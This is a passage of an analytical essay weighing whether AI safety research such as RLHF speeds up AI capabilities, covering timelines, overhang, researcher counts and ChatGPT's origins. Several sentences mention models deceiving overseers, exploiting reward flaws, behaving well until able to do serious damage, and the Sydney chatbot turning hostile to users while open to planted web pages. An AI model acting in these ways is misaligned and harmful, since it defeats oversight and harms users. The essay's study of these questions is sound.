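In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation issued a joint call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and ARIA, a British government research agency. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, offered grants of up to $1 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. The foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making agents more capable without a clear safety motivation, including work on their general ability to cooperate. A project is ineligible, however the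 applicants present it, if its main result is better performance and the safety analysis is minor or an afterthought.

Like the NSF programme, the 2026 call focuses on a project's main purpose. A project with a serious safety aim could qualify under either, even if it had a substantial capability externality. This condition is much weaker than the one Hendrycks recommends, but funders also have less need for a strict rule. Their reviewers can compare many proposals and don't have to defend a project of their own, so one of his main reasons for distrusting case-by-case judgement applies less to them. It still applies to some extent, because a funder such as Google DeepMind also builds and sells AI systems.

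## Timelines and research that cannot be hurried

Christiano's defence of mixed projects assumes that a large enough safety gain can make up for a capability gain. In 2022 Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for theoretical work on alignment, argued that it often can't. He kept meeting researchers who said their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capabilities. He thought most such work did more harm than good, because it brought forward the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the extra alignment research couldn't make up for the lost time.

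### Soares's toy model

Soares supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research:

- 900 person-years are parallel work, in pieces that take five years each. 180 people could do it all in five years. More realistically, Soares says, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time.
- 100 person-years are serial work, in four chunks that take 25 years each. People can work on all four at once, but nobody can finish any of them in less than 25 years, however many colleagues join in.

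If AGI is 26 years away and the serial work starts now, researchers will finish it with a year to spare. Suppose a project shortens timelines by two years but completes all 900 person-years of parallel work. That is nine-tenths of the work alignment requires, so the project's safety-capabilities ratio looks excellent. But AGI now arrives after 24 years, when each serial chunk needs another year, and the attempt to align it fails. The project didn't help, because researchers already had plenty of time to do the parallel work.

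As long as there are enough researchers for the parallel work, success in this model requires only that

T ≥ L,

where T is the number of years until AGI and L is the length of the longest necessary chunk. Losing two years matters only if it takes T below L:

| Years until AGI, T | Longest chunk, L | Years to spare | Effect of losing two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 25 | 1 | Fatal |
| 40 | 25 | 15 | None |
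| 26 | 5 | 21 | None |
| 40 | 5 | 35 | None |
| 20 | 25 | −5 | None, because the work was never going to be ready |

Under this model, safety and capability can't be traded at a fixed rate, because losing a year does no harm when there is time to spare but is disastrous when there isn't.

In practice nobody knows T, so the chance of success falls gradually as time is lost, rather than all at once. Losing two years lowers it by the probability that AGI would have arrived between L and L + 2 years from now. For someone who thinks every date between 5 and 45 years away is equally likely, and that L is 25, the reduction is 2/40, or 5 percentage points. That is a large reduction for one project to cause, but the project would still be worth doing if it raised the chance of success by more than 5 points in some other way.

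Soares thinks the work most likely to be serial is developing theories of minds and optimisation, and finding the right concepts for thinking about them. He believes technical fields often build up around subtly bad concepts, until a new generation knows the field well enough to see the problem and is young enough to find another approach. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough no matter how many people join, and he considers even 25 years optimistic. Observing how current models behave is much easier to do in parallel, since a thousand people can make a thousand observations at once. Soares places most modern alignment research somewhere in between.

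Soares doesn't object to every capability externality. He is fairly positive about some theoretical research on agents that might advance capabilities, partly because it works on the serial bottleneck and partly because he expects the researchers to be careful about what they publish. The minimal-externalities rule depends only on how much a project advances capabilities, so it doesn't allow this exception. Soares also considers whether more people could have produced the same kind of safety gain later.

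### What the model takes for granted

The conclusion depends on three premises: some necessary work is irreducibly serial, that work is under way now, and success needs all of it.

The argument assumes that the serial work is already under way. If nobody can usefully begin until more capable models exist, a capability gain brings forward both the start of that work and the deadline, and the time between them may not change. *AI pause will likely backfire* gives some reason to think this was the case for many years. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and mostly did theory. According to the article, MIRI has since admitted that its efforts failed, and researchers now widely regard Stuart Russell's "assistance game" programme, begun in 2016, as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning.

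This is an opponent's summary, and failure doesn't refute Soares, who thinks a field's first set of concepts is usually wrong and that someone has to work through it before anyone can find a better one. But from outside, a field that is a third of the way to an answer can look much like one that is making no progress.

The claim that the work is serial is also open to doubt. Adding people and money often speeds up engineering, as it does in wartime. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that alignment will probably resemble engineering, because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, hacks and intuitions, with little help from sophisticated theory. Defenders of Soares answer that engineers can work in parallel once somebody has worked out what to build. They think nobody knew in 2022 how to align AGI even in principle, so there was no well-specified problem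 to divide among a thousand engineers.

Experimental research has its own delays, though. Christiano began testing RLHF on language models in 2017 and hoped to finish a version in the first half of 2018. The work took about two and a half times as long as he had planned because his colleagues first had to build the infrastructure for working with such models.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why more researchers don't always help. His subject is AI research in general, including research done by AI systems. However many engineers join a robot factory, they won't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A training run likewise consists partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. And a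 million researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating each other's work and can learn from each other's results. We can write Trammell's proposal roughly as

effective research = min(R, P),

where R is the amount of research effort available and P is how much of it existing tools and organisation can use at once. Once R exceeds P, extra people add nothing until somebody improves the tools.

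This supports Soares up to a point. Serial bottlenecks exist even in experimental fields, but they aren't fixed, because a good enough simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes together. Whether a piece of alignment research takes 25 years or five may depend on the tools as well as the problem. Trammell says hardly anyone has studied how much AI research can be done in parallel.

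Capability research can have serial bottlenecks too. If the last obstacle to AGI were a single slow line of work, a safety researcher who sped up everything else wouldn't bring AGI any closer. But forecasters seem to expect much shorter bottlenecks than those in Soares's model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by the forecaster Brendan Halstead, allows for unknown serial bottlenecks in a quarter of its simulations. In those simulations, the step from AI that can take over coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes at least six months. Soares's worry still applies if alignment needs decades of serial work and AGI needs only months.

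Finally, success may not require all of the work. Researchers might never have a complete theory of alignment but still develop a craft good enough for the next generation of systems. They could use those systems to improve the craft, then apply it to the generation after that. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers how AI systems could do such research as well as people and much faster. On this view, the outcome depends on whether the craft stays ahead of each new generation, rather than on any single 25-year chunk of work. If progress between generations is gradual, this seems to describe what AI companies do better than Soares's model does. If capabilities jump suddenly, the craft may fail when people need it most.

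One critic of Soares thought he was focusing on the wrong period. The critic wanted to lengthen the time between people understanding the basic route to AGI and AI becoming far more intelligent than people, and guessed that each doubling of this period was worth about 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On this view, bringing both dates forward by two years would do no harm, but bringing forward only the later one would, because it would shorten the period. One reply was that people may build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of, in which case there is no such period to lengthen. The critic's view may also have different implications now than in 2022. If the route to AGI turns out to be the one companies are already following, with larger models and more reinforcement learning, the period has begun and further capability gains can only shorten it.

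### The overhang argument

Christiano doubts that delay is worth as much as it appears, because faster progress later may cancel some of it. He says avoiding RLHF could create an overhang, which is unused potential that builds up during a delay, in two ways. People would underestimate what AI systems can do for longer, then react more abruptly when they found out. And if less useful products slowed the growth in spending on training, companies could increase spending faster later. Christiano would much rather have the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a company already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase.

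He thinks the lost time would come at the worst moment, because he expects most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous. Only then can they study realistic cases of a model deceiving its overseers or exploiting flaws in how people reward it. He expects these effects together to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF. That would still leave some benefit from delay to weigh against whatever good RLHF does.

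*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, which defends pauses in AI development, gives an example that we can extend. Suppose capabilities normally rise by one point a year from zero, AGI arrives at ten points, and researchers can do the most useful safety work from seven points onwards. A policy then holds capabilities at zero for nine years:

| | AGI arrives after | Years below 7 points | Years from 7 to 10 points |
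|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 years | 7 | 3 |
| Delay, then 1 point a year | 19 years | 16 | 3 |
| Delay, then 2 points a year | 14 years | 12.5 | 1.5 |
| Delay, then 10 points a year | 10 years | 9.7 | 0.3 |

If progress catches up completely, as in the last row, researchers gain 2.7 early years and lose 2.7 late ones, which is a bad trade for anyone who agrees with Christiano that late work is more valuable. If progress only doubles in speed, they gain 5.5 early years and lose 1.5 late ones, so delay is harmful only if a late year is worth more than about 3.7 early ones. If progress resumes at its old speed, they lose no late years.

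Much therefore depends on how fast progress would be after a pause. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* argues that complete catch-up is unlikely because a pause would also slow the things progress depends on. Chip makers would invest less in research and factories, AI companies would build less infrastructure, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of these inputs have to be built up in sequence, which takes time, so a company couldn't use the whole overhang at once. If the final approach to superintelligence would normally take a couple of years, the overhang would have to disappear within months for researchers to lose much time. The post also argues that catch-up growth is an indirect effect of a pause, and that without examining the details we should expect the direct effect to be larger.

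Other technologies offer little evidence of overhang. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped progress and rapid catch-up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which rose steadily until 1939 and then rose little until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Optical cables also had a pause followed by rapid growth, but a technical difficulty in the cables themselves caused the pause.

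AI Impacts suggests that governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, a 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research gave way to strict guidelines. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not all return.

These comparisons are reassuring only if AI resembles the other technologies. A commenter on the AI Impacts post objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. One reader of *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated the effect of a three-year pause. With 64 times as much computing power per dollar, algorithms 64 times as efficient and eight times as much spending, the next training run would be effectively about 32,000 times larger. The estimate assumes that chips go through three new generations in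 three years, each four times better than the last, and that the pause slows nothing except the largest runs. If each of the three factors only doubled every year, the next run would still be effectively 512 times larger (8 × 8 × 8).

The disagreement is partly about what people would pause. Stopping all AI research would reduce demand for chips and experts, so there would be less catching up to do after the pause. Stopping only the largest training runs would leave most of that demand in place, so the overhang could be substantial.

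When safety researchers merely decline to do capability work, companies go on buying chips and training larger models, and lack only what those researchers would have invented. When somebody else invents it, companies can apply it at once to models that are already much larger, which produces a sudden jump in capabilities known as overhang. Christiano explains ChatGPT's success in a similar way. He thinks language models had become much better than most people realised, and that people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. This makes overhang quite plausible for the individual methods that safety researchers might hold back. But if a method would have sped up the field only slightly, the overhang from holding it back should also be small. It would reduce the already small benefit of holding the method back, without causing much harm.

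### Early and late safety work

Starting the late period sooner helps safety research only if it also makes that period longer. The late period will come anyway, and bringing it forward by five years without lengthening it has much the same effect as putting every safety researcher to sleep for five years. People who argue for haste because late work is valuable therefore also need the overhang argument.

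Researchers in the late period will have a dangerous system to study, and probably more money and more colleagues, since a visible danger attracts attention. But they are likely to be in a hurry, because a less careful competitor may be only months behind. They can't hire many people quickly without accepting some who know little about the subject. They may also find a fault in a nearly finished system without knowing how to repair it. If the remedy is to start again with a different design, researchers need to know years earlier, while other designs can still compete.

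New ideas also take time to spread. People have to refine the arguments, gather evidence and learn to explain the ideas clearly, and some experts will resist them for years. If an alignment method depends on a counterintuitive idea, it may not be enough for one team to discover it shortly before AGI arrives.

However, safety research can be done too early. Christiano started working on RLHF when he did partly because he thinks it is hard to make progress on the difficult problems of alignment before implementing basic solutions. He hoped to move on to more ambitious methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge between them, but those methods needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had expected. He considers this the strongest argument that his early work achieved little, since researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF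 and spent the time on approaches that worked with small models.

This suggests starting with projects that need a long time but not a powerful model, such as developing concepts, training people and building tools, since work that does need a powerful model can wait for one.

### If AGI is close

Estimates of how much time is left are very uncertain and have changed a lot recently. The AI Futures Project, a research group that tries to predict the path to superintelligence, revised its forecasts three times in 2026. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. An automated coder is AI that a company would keep even if doing so meant losing all its human software engineers.

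In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace even the best team of human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

Lifland and colleagues' biggest reason was an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. From this estimate they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given that less than a 4% chance. Their simpler extrapolations put the arrival of the AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned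 that the modelling might contain errors, but they doubted that any would change the broad conclusion.

Others expect much longer timelines. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, reports that a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) gave a median date of 2050. Under the panel's definition, AI must outperform leading experts at non-physical work for no more than five times the cost of a person. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's estimate. Lee also notes that the *State of AI Report* predicts AGI for 2027 without defining it, which will make the prediction hard to score.

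Recent experience favours the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve a mathematics problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took six to 18. Todd also found that forecasters were right not to expect large effects on employment or economic output yet, so fast progress on benchmarks doesn't show when AI will be able to do nearly every job.

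Short timelines make lost time matter more in one way. In December 2026, a month is about 8% of the time left for someone who expects AGI at the end of 2027, and about a third of 1% for someone who expects it at the end of 2050. On the shorter timeline, a few weeks could decide whether a safeguard that needs another year of work is ready in time.

Short timelines also weaken Soares's argument in another way. A 25-year programme that began when he wrote in 2022 would end in 2047. If AGI arrives in 2050, the programme could absorb a two-year delay but not a four-year one. If AGI arrives in 2027, the programme would finish 20 years too late, and only a very long pause, not restraint by safety researchers, could give it enough time. Lifland and colleagues want a pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, because they don't think companies are on track to align the kind of AI researcher they expect.

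Soares partly anticipated this. He wrote that having decades would require AGI to come later than his median date, but that he expected futures that go well to have had more time. If alignment is possible only with decades of work, it makes sense to plan for the futures that contain those decades, even if they are unlikely. For someone who gives a 4% chance to AGI arriving in 2047 or 2048, losing two years could still lower the chance of a good outcome by up to four percentage points.

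But planning only for long timelines is a mistake if useful work can be done in short ones. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 can work on monitoring, tests for deception or plans for an international agreement, all of which have serial steps that take weeks or months. A capability gain could leave too little time for these as well. With only a year left, though, the parallel work is probably unfinished too, so more of it could be useful, unlike in Soares's example. A project that advances both safety and capabilities may then be worthwhile even if it brings AGI sooner, provided the safety work is ready to use before AGI arrives.

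## How much one safety researcher's capability contributions matter

In Soares's example, a single project brings AGI forward by two years. Christiano thinks ordinary safety research has a much smaller effect. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, and the field is crowded enough that each extra person adds less than the one before. He therefore expects their accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress, though he allows that the details of a particular case could show otherwise.

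### What an average researcher adds

Christiano roughly estimates that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying at all about capability externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. Even an extra 10% of researchers working directly on capabilities would probably speed it up by only about 3%, because of crowding and because progress also depends on computing power.

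The second estimate implies steeply diminishing returns. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to Lᵅ, where L is the number of capability researchers. Then 1.1ᵅ = 1.03, so α is about 0.31, and doubling the number of researchers would make progress only 24% faster. A commenter on Soares's argument guessed that AGI would take 5–10% longer if a fifth of capability researchers left to work on alignment. With α = 0.31, it would take about 7% longer, so the two guesses agree, but neither is based on measurement.

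As a rough illustration, if 1,000 safety researchers make progress 1% faster for a decade, ten years of progress takes 10/1.01 ≈ 9.9 years. That brings AGI forward by about 36 days, or under an hour per researcher. If the same 1,000 people had worked on capabilities and sped up the field by 3%, they would have brought AGI forward by about 106 days, or two and a half hours each.

One researcher's hour is small because it is a total divided by 1,000, and the good that each researcher does is small for the same reason. In the earlier example, AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time over a 40-year period and success depends on finishing a long programme of research first, so losing 36 days lowers the chance of success by about 0.25 percentage points. The 1,000 researchers do more good than harm if their safety work raises the chance by more than that. For one researcher, the harm and the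 benefit are both a thousand times smaller, so the comparison comes out the same. Another commenter on Soares's argument said that someone whose impact is small can still choose its size and direction.

The argument that one safety researcher's capability contributions are too small to matter works only if the safety benefit of their work is not equally small. It seems reasonable to hope that a tenth of all AI researchers could raise the chance of success by more than a quarter of a percentage point, though someone who thinks most safety research achieves nothing would disagree.

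One of Christiano's critics objected that progress on capabilities is far easier than progress on alignment. Christiano answered that this makes everyone's capability work more productive, so the share of progress due to safety researchers stays the same. He is right about the share, but if alignment is that much harder, there is also less benefit to weigh against the harm, which his answer doesn't address.

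### Counting the researchers

A tally from September 2025 counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The person who made it had estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. Only the technical figures matter much here, because people who work on policy rarely develop better training methods.

The tally covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics and several Chinese groups. One academic commented that it listed 10 people at his research centre, which had about 18. The tally also includes some people who mostly do other things. It lists 25 people at a Cambridge centre, but a member of that centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

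Estimates for the companies differ even more. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of her column, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Of these, Mentat places about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

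The 2025 tally counted only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. Half a year of hiring can't plausibly explain most of the difference between 15 and 200. The rest presumably comes from what each count includes, since a company may classify alignment research, attempts to break its own models, content moderation and policy all as safety.

Capability researchers are harder to count because companies usually disclose only their total staff, if that. Epoch AI (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each grown to thousands of full-time employees but still had far fewer than Google DeepMind. According to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart for the news site The Information, the company had around 3,000 employees as of May 2026. These totals include salespeople, lawyers and support staff. They also aren't fully comparable between companies, because Google's figure covers its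 main AI division and may leave out support roles that OpenAI's includes (Epoch AI, *AI Companies*).

Safety researchers are therefore probably a larger share of researchers than of employees. If a third of those 11,000 employees were researchers, including all 373 safety staff, safety staff would make up about 10% of the researchers. The one-third is a guess, but the calculation suggests that Christiano's hypothetical 10% is plausible for the leading companies.

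It is unclear whether safety researchers' share of the field is rising or falling. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* calculates from Epoch AI's data that OpenAI's staff was growing by a factor of 1.7 a year and Anthropic's by a factor of 3, while the tally of technical safety researchers grew by about 21% a year. If those rates continued, safety researchers would soon be a much smaller fraction of the field. However, AI safety fellowship programmes expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 tally. It is not known how many of these graduates will find research jobs.

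### When a few ideas do most of the work

The average of just under an hour per researcher can mislead if a few ideas have most of the effect. Suppose ten of the 1,000 safety researchers in the illustration account for 90% of the 36 days. Each of the ten then brings AGI forward by more than three days, and each of the other 990 by about five minutes.

Christiano's estimate of his own influence fits this pattern. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thinks it accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years and perhaps shortened timelines by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. That is around 100 times the average in the illustration, even though his argument relies on averages.

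If the 1% estimate is right, a heavy-tailed distribution of contributions among researchers doesn't make the total any larger. But the estimate assumes that safety researchers produce no more than their share of the most important ideas. A participant in Christiano's exchange with Hendrycks doubted this. He thought people worried about AGI were unusually able to picture what it would be like, and unusually keen to look for designs more interesting than bigger networks. He gave RLHF as an example and expected interpretability research to become another.

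Christiano agreed that safety researchers have many such ideas but thought most of them irrelevant to progress. He thought the field persistently overvalues clever ideas compared with spending money on larger models. He counted even RLHF as an unclever idea, because it consists of choosing what you want and optimising for it. He thought that safety-minded people, to the extent that they have accelerated AI, did so almost entirely by getting the field to scale up sooner, above all through OpenAI's training of GPT-3.

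The people who built GPT-3 were deliberately trying to make a big advance, so it wasn't a capability externality. Hendrycks's rule would have forbidden it, and so would Christiano's narrower rule against scaling up in order to study safety sooner. Hendrycks and Christiano therefore agree about what may be the largest single case, and disagree about smaller, unintended effects.

If the effect is as concentrated as Christiano's estimates suggest, the field could avoid most of the harm by being careful with a handful of projects, provided someone recognised them in time. It might help to look for methods that apply to almost any model, especially at companies that can put them straight into products. But RLHF would not have been an obvious candidate, because before 2017 most of the machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements.

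### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Christiano first wrote about training AI on human ratings in 2015. He thought it was the simplest plausible way to align an AI system, but he expected it to have problems eventually, because people can't always judge the consequences of an action, and a system might behave well until it could do serious damage too quickly for anyone to correct it. He wanted to study remedies for these problems, such as having AI systems help the human evaluators. But the remedies also depended on learning from expensive feedback, and few people were interested in fixing a method they didn't expect to work at all.

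When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered a demonstration using feedback generated by a program. His manager, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him that human feedback would be more convincing. The first project went surprisingly well. An early attempt with language models that year didn't look promising enough to expand, but Geoffrey Irving, who had just joined OpenAI, started a larger team in 2018 and finished a first version in 2019.

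Irving then moved to DeepMind and Christiano took over. The team improved the method until it seemed ready to use in products, and some members began doing so. That effort, eventually led by Ryan Lowe, became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. OpenAI later used much the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

This history is behind Hendrycks's charge that the work on InstructGPT hastened ChatGPT and the investment that followed, "decisively hastening the onset of x-risks". The charge is serious because the people responsible meant to reduce the risk and none of the early papers looked dangerous when they appeared.

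Christiano attributes the hype mainly to OpenAI's decision to give everyone free access, since Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant without attracting much attention. He thinks critics should object to labs that generate hype for their own advantage rather than to safety research that makes products more viable.

### Whether ChatGPT needed RLHF

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had the most detailed argument about the size of the effect. Habryka gave RLHF most of the credit for ChatGPT's success because he considered it almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

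Christiano disagreed. The underlying model had improved a good deal since GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas GPT-3 was mainly a tool for software developers. ChatGPT was also very easy to try, and most people hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people, would have had a very similar effect.

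OpenAI had released two versions of its improved model, text-davinci-002 with supervised training and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, which allow a partial comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. Another commenter had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 and found ChatGPT much better on the day it came out, but ChatGPT also seemed able to keep track of a longer conversation, which may have nothing to do with RLHF.

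RLHF may help a chatbot only a little with giving good answers but a lot with avoiding terrible ones. A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries mostly about the terrible ones, so average quality may be the wrong thing to compare. Habryka thought offensive or controversial statements had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots, and that preventing them by collecting example conversations would have been much harder than with RLHF.

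Some unexpected evidence for this argument came in February 2023, when Microsoft released a Bing search chatbot, code-named Sydney, that became hostile and threatening towards some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, Habryka said, the next best method had produced a product that wasn't commercially viable. One reply was that Microsoft had done the supervised training badly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, and older models trained without RLHF didn't. Sydney could also search the web, so hostile users could plant pages for it to find, which makes it hard to compare with other chatbots.

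Sydney is weak evidence because nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained it. But it does show that a capable model can be very hard to release when its worst answers are bad enough. That supports Habryka's general point that measuring average performance underestimates RLHF's value to a company.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. It then turned out that Habryka was counting everything that companies such as Google and Microsoft spend on AI, a total of perhaps $200–500 billion in 2023. On that definition $10 billion is a rise of 2–5%, which Christiano was probably happy to accept. They still reached different answers about timelines:

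| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in AI investment due to ChatGPT | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Effect of this money on timelines | No special adjustment | 3–5 times that of average AI investment |
| Effect on competition | No special adjustment | A small chance of a huge effect |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

Christiano calculated that a 2–5% rise might bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. His overall estimate of the time OpenAI would have saved by not releasing ChatGPT is one to four weeks. Habryka thought much of the new money would go directly towards AGI rather than ordinary applications. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's factor of 3–5 gives three to ten weeks, so this guess explains much of the difference between their estimates. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the factor.

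Both estimates concern ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit, which comes to four to eight weeks or more. Christiano didn't name a share, but if he gave RLHF a tenth, his estimate for it would be three days at most. In the earlier example with 40 years of possible dates, four to eight weeks lowers the chance of success by about 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, and three days by about 0.02. RLHF would have to be very useful for safety to make up for the larger loss, but not for the smaller one.

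One commenter thought Habryka's total for AI investment was far too high. If a large technology company invested $50 billion a year in AI, and each employee cost $900,000 including equipment, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The companies in question had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees altogether. But Habryka justified his $10 billion as a plausible share of the total, so a smaller total would reduce both numbers. Christiano's calculation depends on the percentage, which could stay about the same.

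What would have happened without ChatGPT matters more. If people would have noticed how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out in March 2023, as Christiano thinks, ChatGPT moved investment forward by about 15 weeks at most instead of creating it. We can write the effect as

time lost = g × τ,

where g is how much faster the field moves after an event and τ is how much earlier the event happens. If public excitement makes the field 20% faster and ChatGPT caused it 15 weeks early, AGI arrives three weeks sooner. If it makes the field only 5% faster, the effect is about five days. To get 16 weeks with g = 20%, ChatGPT would have had to bring the excitement forward by more than a year and a half.

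In February 2023, analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, faster than any previous consumer application. In response, Habryka became more confident that ChatGPT was exceptional and raised his estimate of its impact by half. Its rapid growth is good evidence that it had a large effect on g, but much weaker evidence about τ, because an equally good chatbot released a few months later might have grown just as fast.

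Neither estimate properly accounts for new competitors entering the field. Habryka worried about this as much as about the lost weeks, because he considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading laboratories at the time.

### How much credit there is to share

Christiano also objected to Habryka's reasoning more generally, because many other things affected AI investment, such as OpenAI's existence, the surprising success of the transformer, GPT-3, and decisions by the leaders of Google and Microsoft. If each of them were credited as generously, the total credit would be vastly more than all the investment there was to explain.

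Impact estimates that add up to more than 100% are a sign of exaggeration when the causes are independent, but they are less of a problem when several causes are all necessary. If ChatGPT needed both a strong model and RLHF, removing either would have prevented its success, so each has a counterfactual impact equal to the whole. The two add up to 200%, but neither figure is wrong. A researcher deciding whether to work on RLHF needs to know what would change if they didn't, and the shares don't have to add up to 100% for that.

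Christiano later pointed out a second reason to be lenient. When causes are independent, their variances add up, so their combined effect is typically smaller than the sum of the sizes of their individual effects. Suppose AI investment depends on 100 independent events, each of which moves it up or down by $10 billion. The variance is 100 × 10² = 10,000, and its square root is 100, so investment typically varies by $100 billion. That variation is compatible with 100 events as large as Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT, even though the sizes of their effects add up to $1,000 billion.

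The objection therefore doesn't refute the $10 billion figure, but it is a useful check against studying one dramatic event closely and forgetting how many others there were. Christiano said he generally puts more weight on fundamentals, such as cheaper computing power, while Habryka thinks more depends on chance events. Calculations about ChatGPT won't settle that difference, which probably explains a good part of their disagreement.

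### Whether others would have done it anyway

Christiano always expected somebody to develop RLHF. He thinks John Schulman, a reinforcement learning researcher at OpenAI, led the team that built ChatGPT and would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka found this unconvincing because Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI. He said better evidence would be RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano and his colleagues hadn't influenced.

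It is hard to find evidence that others would have developed RLHF independently of OpenAI. Anthropic had an RLHF team before ChatGPT came out, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. DeepMind published Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained with RLHF, in September 2022, but one of the researchers was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. The lack of evidence doesn't show that others would have taken much longer, because people who might have developed the method themselves had no reason to do so once OpenAI had published it.

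Another argument for replaceability is that companies quickly find whatever makes money. Habryka recalled Christiano arguing in earlier conversations that RLHF probably wasn't holding back commercial products, because otherwise more capability researchers would have been working on it. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. This argument fits badly with Christiano's view that the field underinvested in larger models for years, since capability researchers who neglected something that valuable could have neglected RLHF too.

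A critic of Christiano argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, his work did nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano rejected both claims. He replied that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner or differently, which can matter a lot. He added that if his work did advance capabilities, one still has to weigh the harm against the benefits.

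His answer to the second half is clearly right. His answer to the first half is also right, but it applies equally to the harm. If RLHF would have arrived two years later without him, he brought forward its commercial uses as well as its uses in safety research. He can't count those two years as a benefit to safety and dismiss the harm because someone else would have caused it.

The two effects need not be the same size, however. Christiano said his team worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, and that companies would have developed it once it did. In the formula, τ could therefore be several years for the safety research that builds on RLHF but only months for products like ChatGPT. Christiano also thought it valuable to steer the field towards a method that lets developers change what they reward, rather than a collection of improvised fixes.

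How much safety researchers gained from the early start is less certain. As Christiano acknowledges, most follow-up work did poorly until models were much larger, so part of the head start was wasted. He still believes it was worth having, because people rarely take a speculative flaw in a method seriously until someone has built the method and observed the flaw. This defence is plausible if only a few days were lost. If Habryka is right that the loss was a month or two, Christiano would need to show that RLHF did more than make later research easier to motivate.

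### Interpretability and reasoning models

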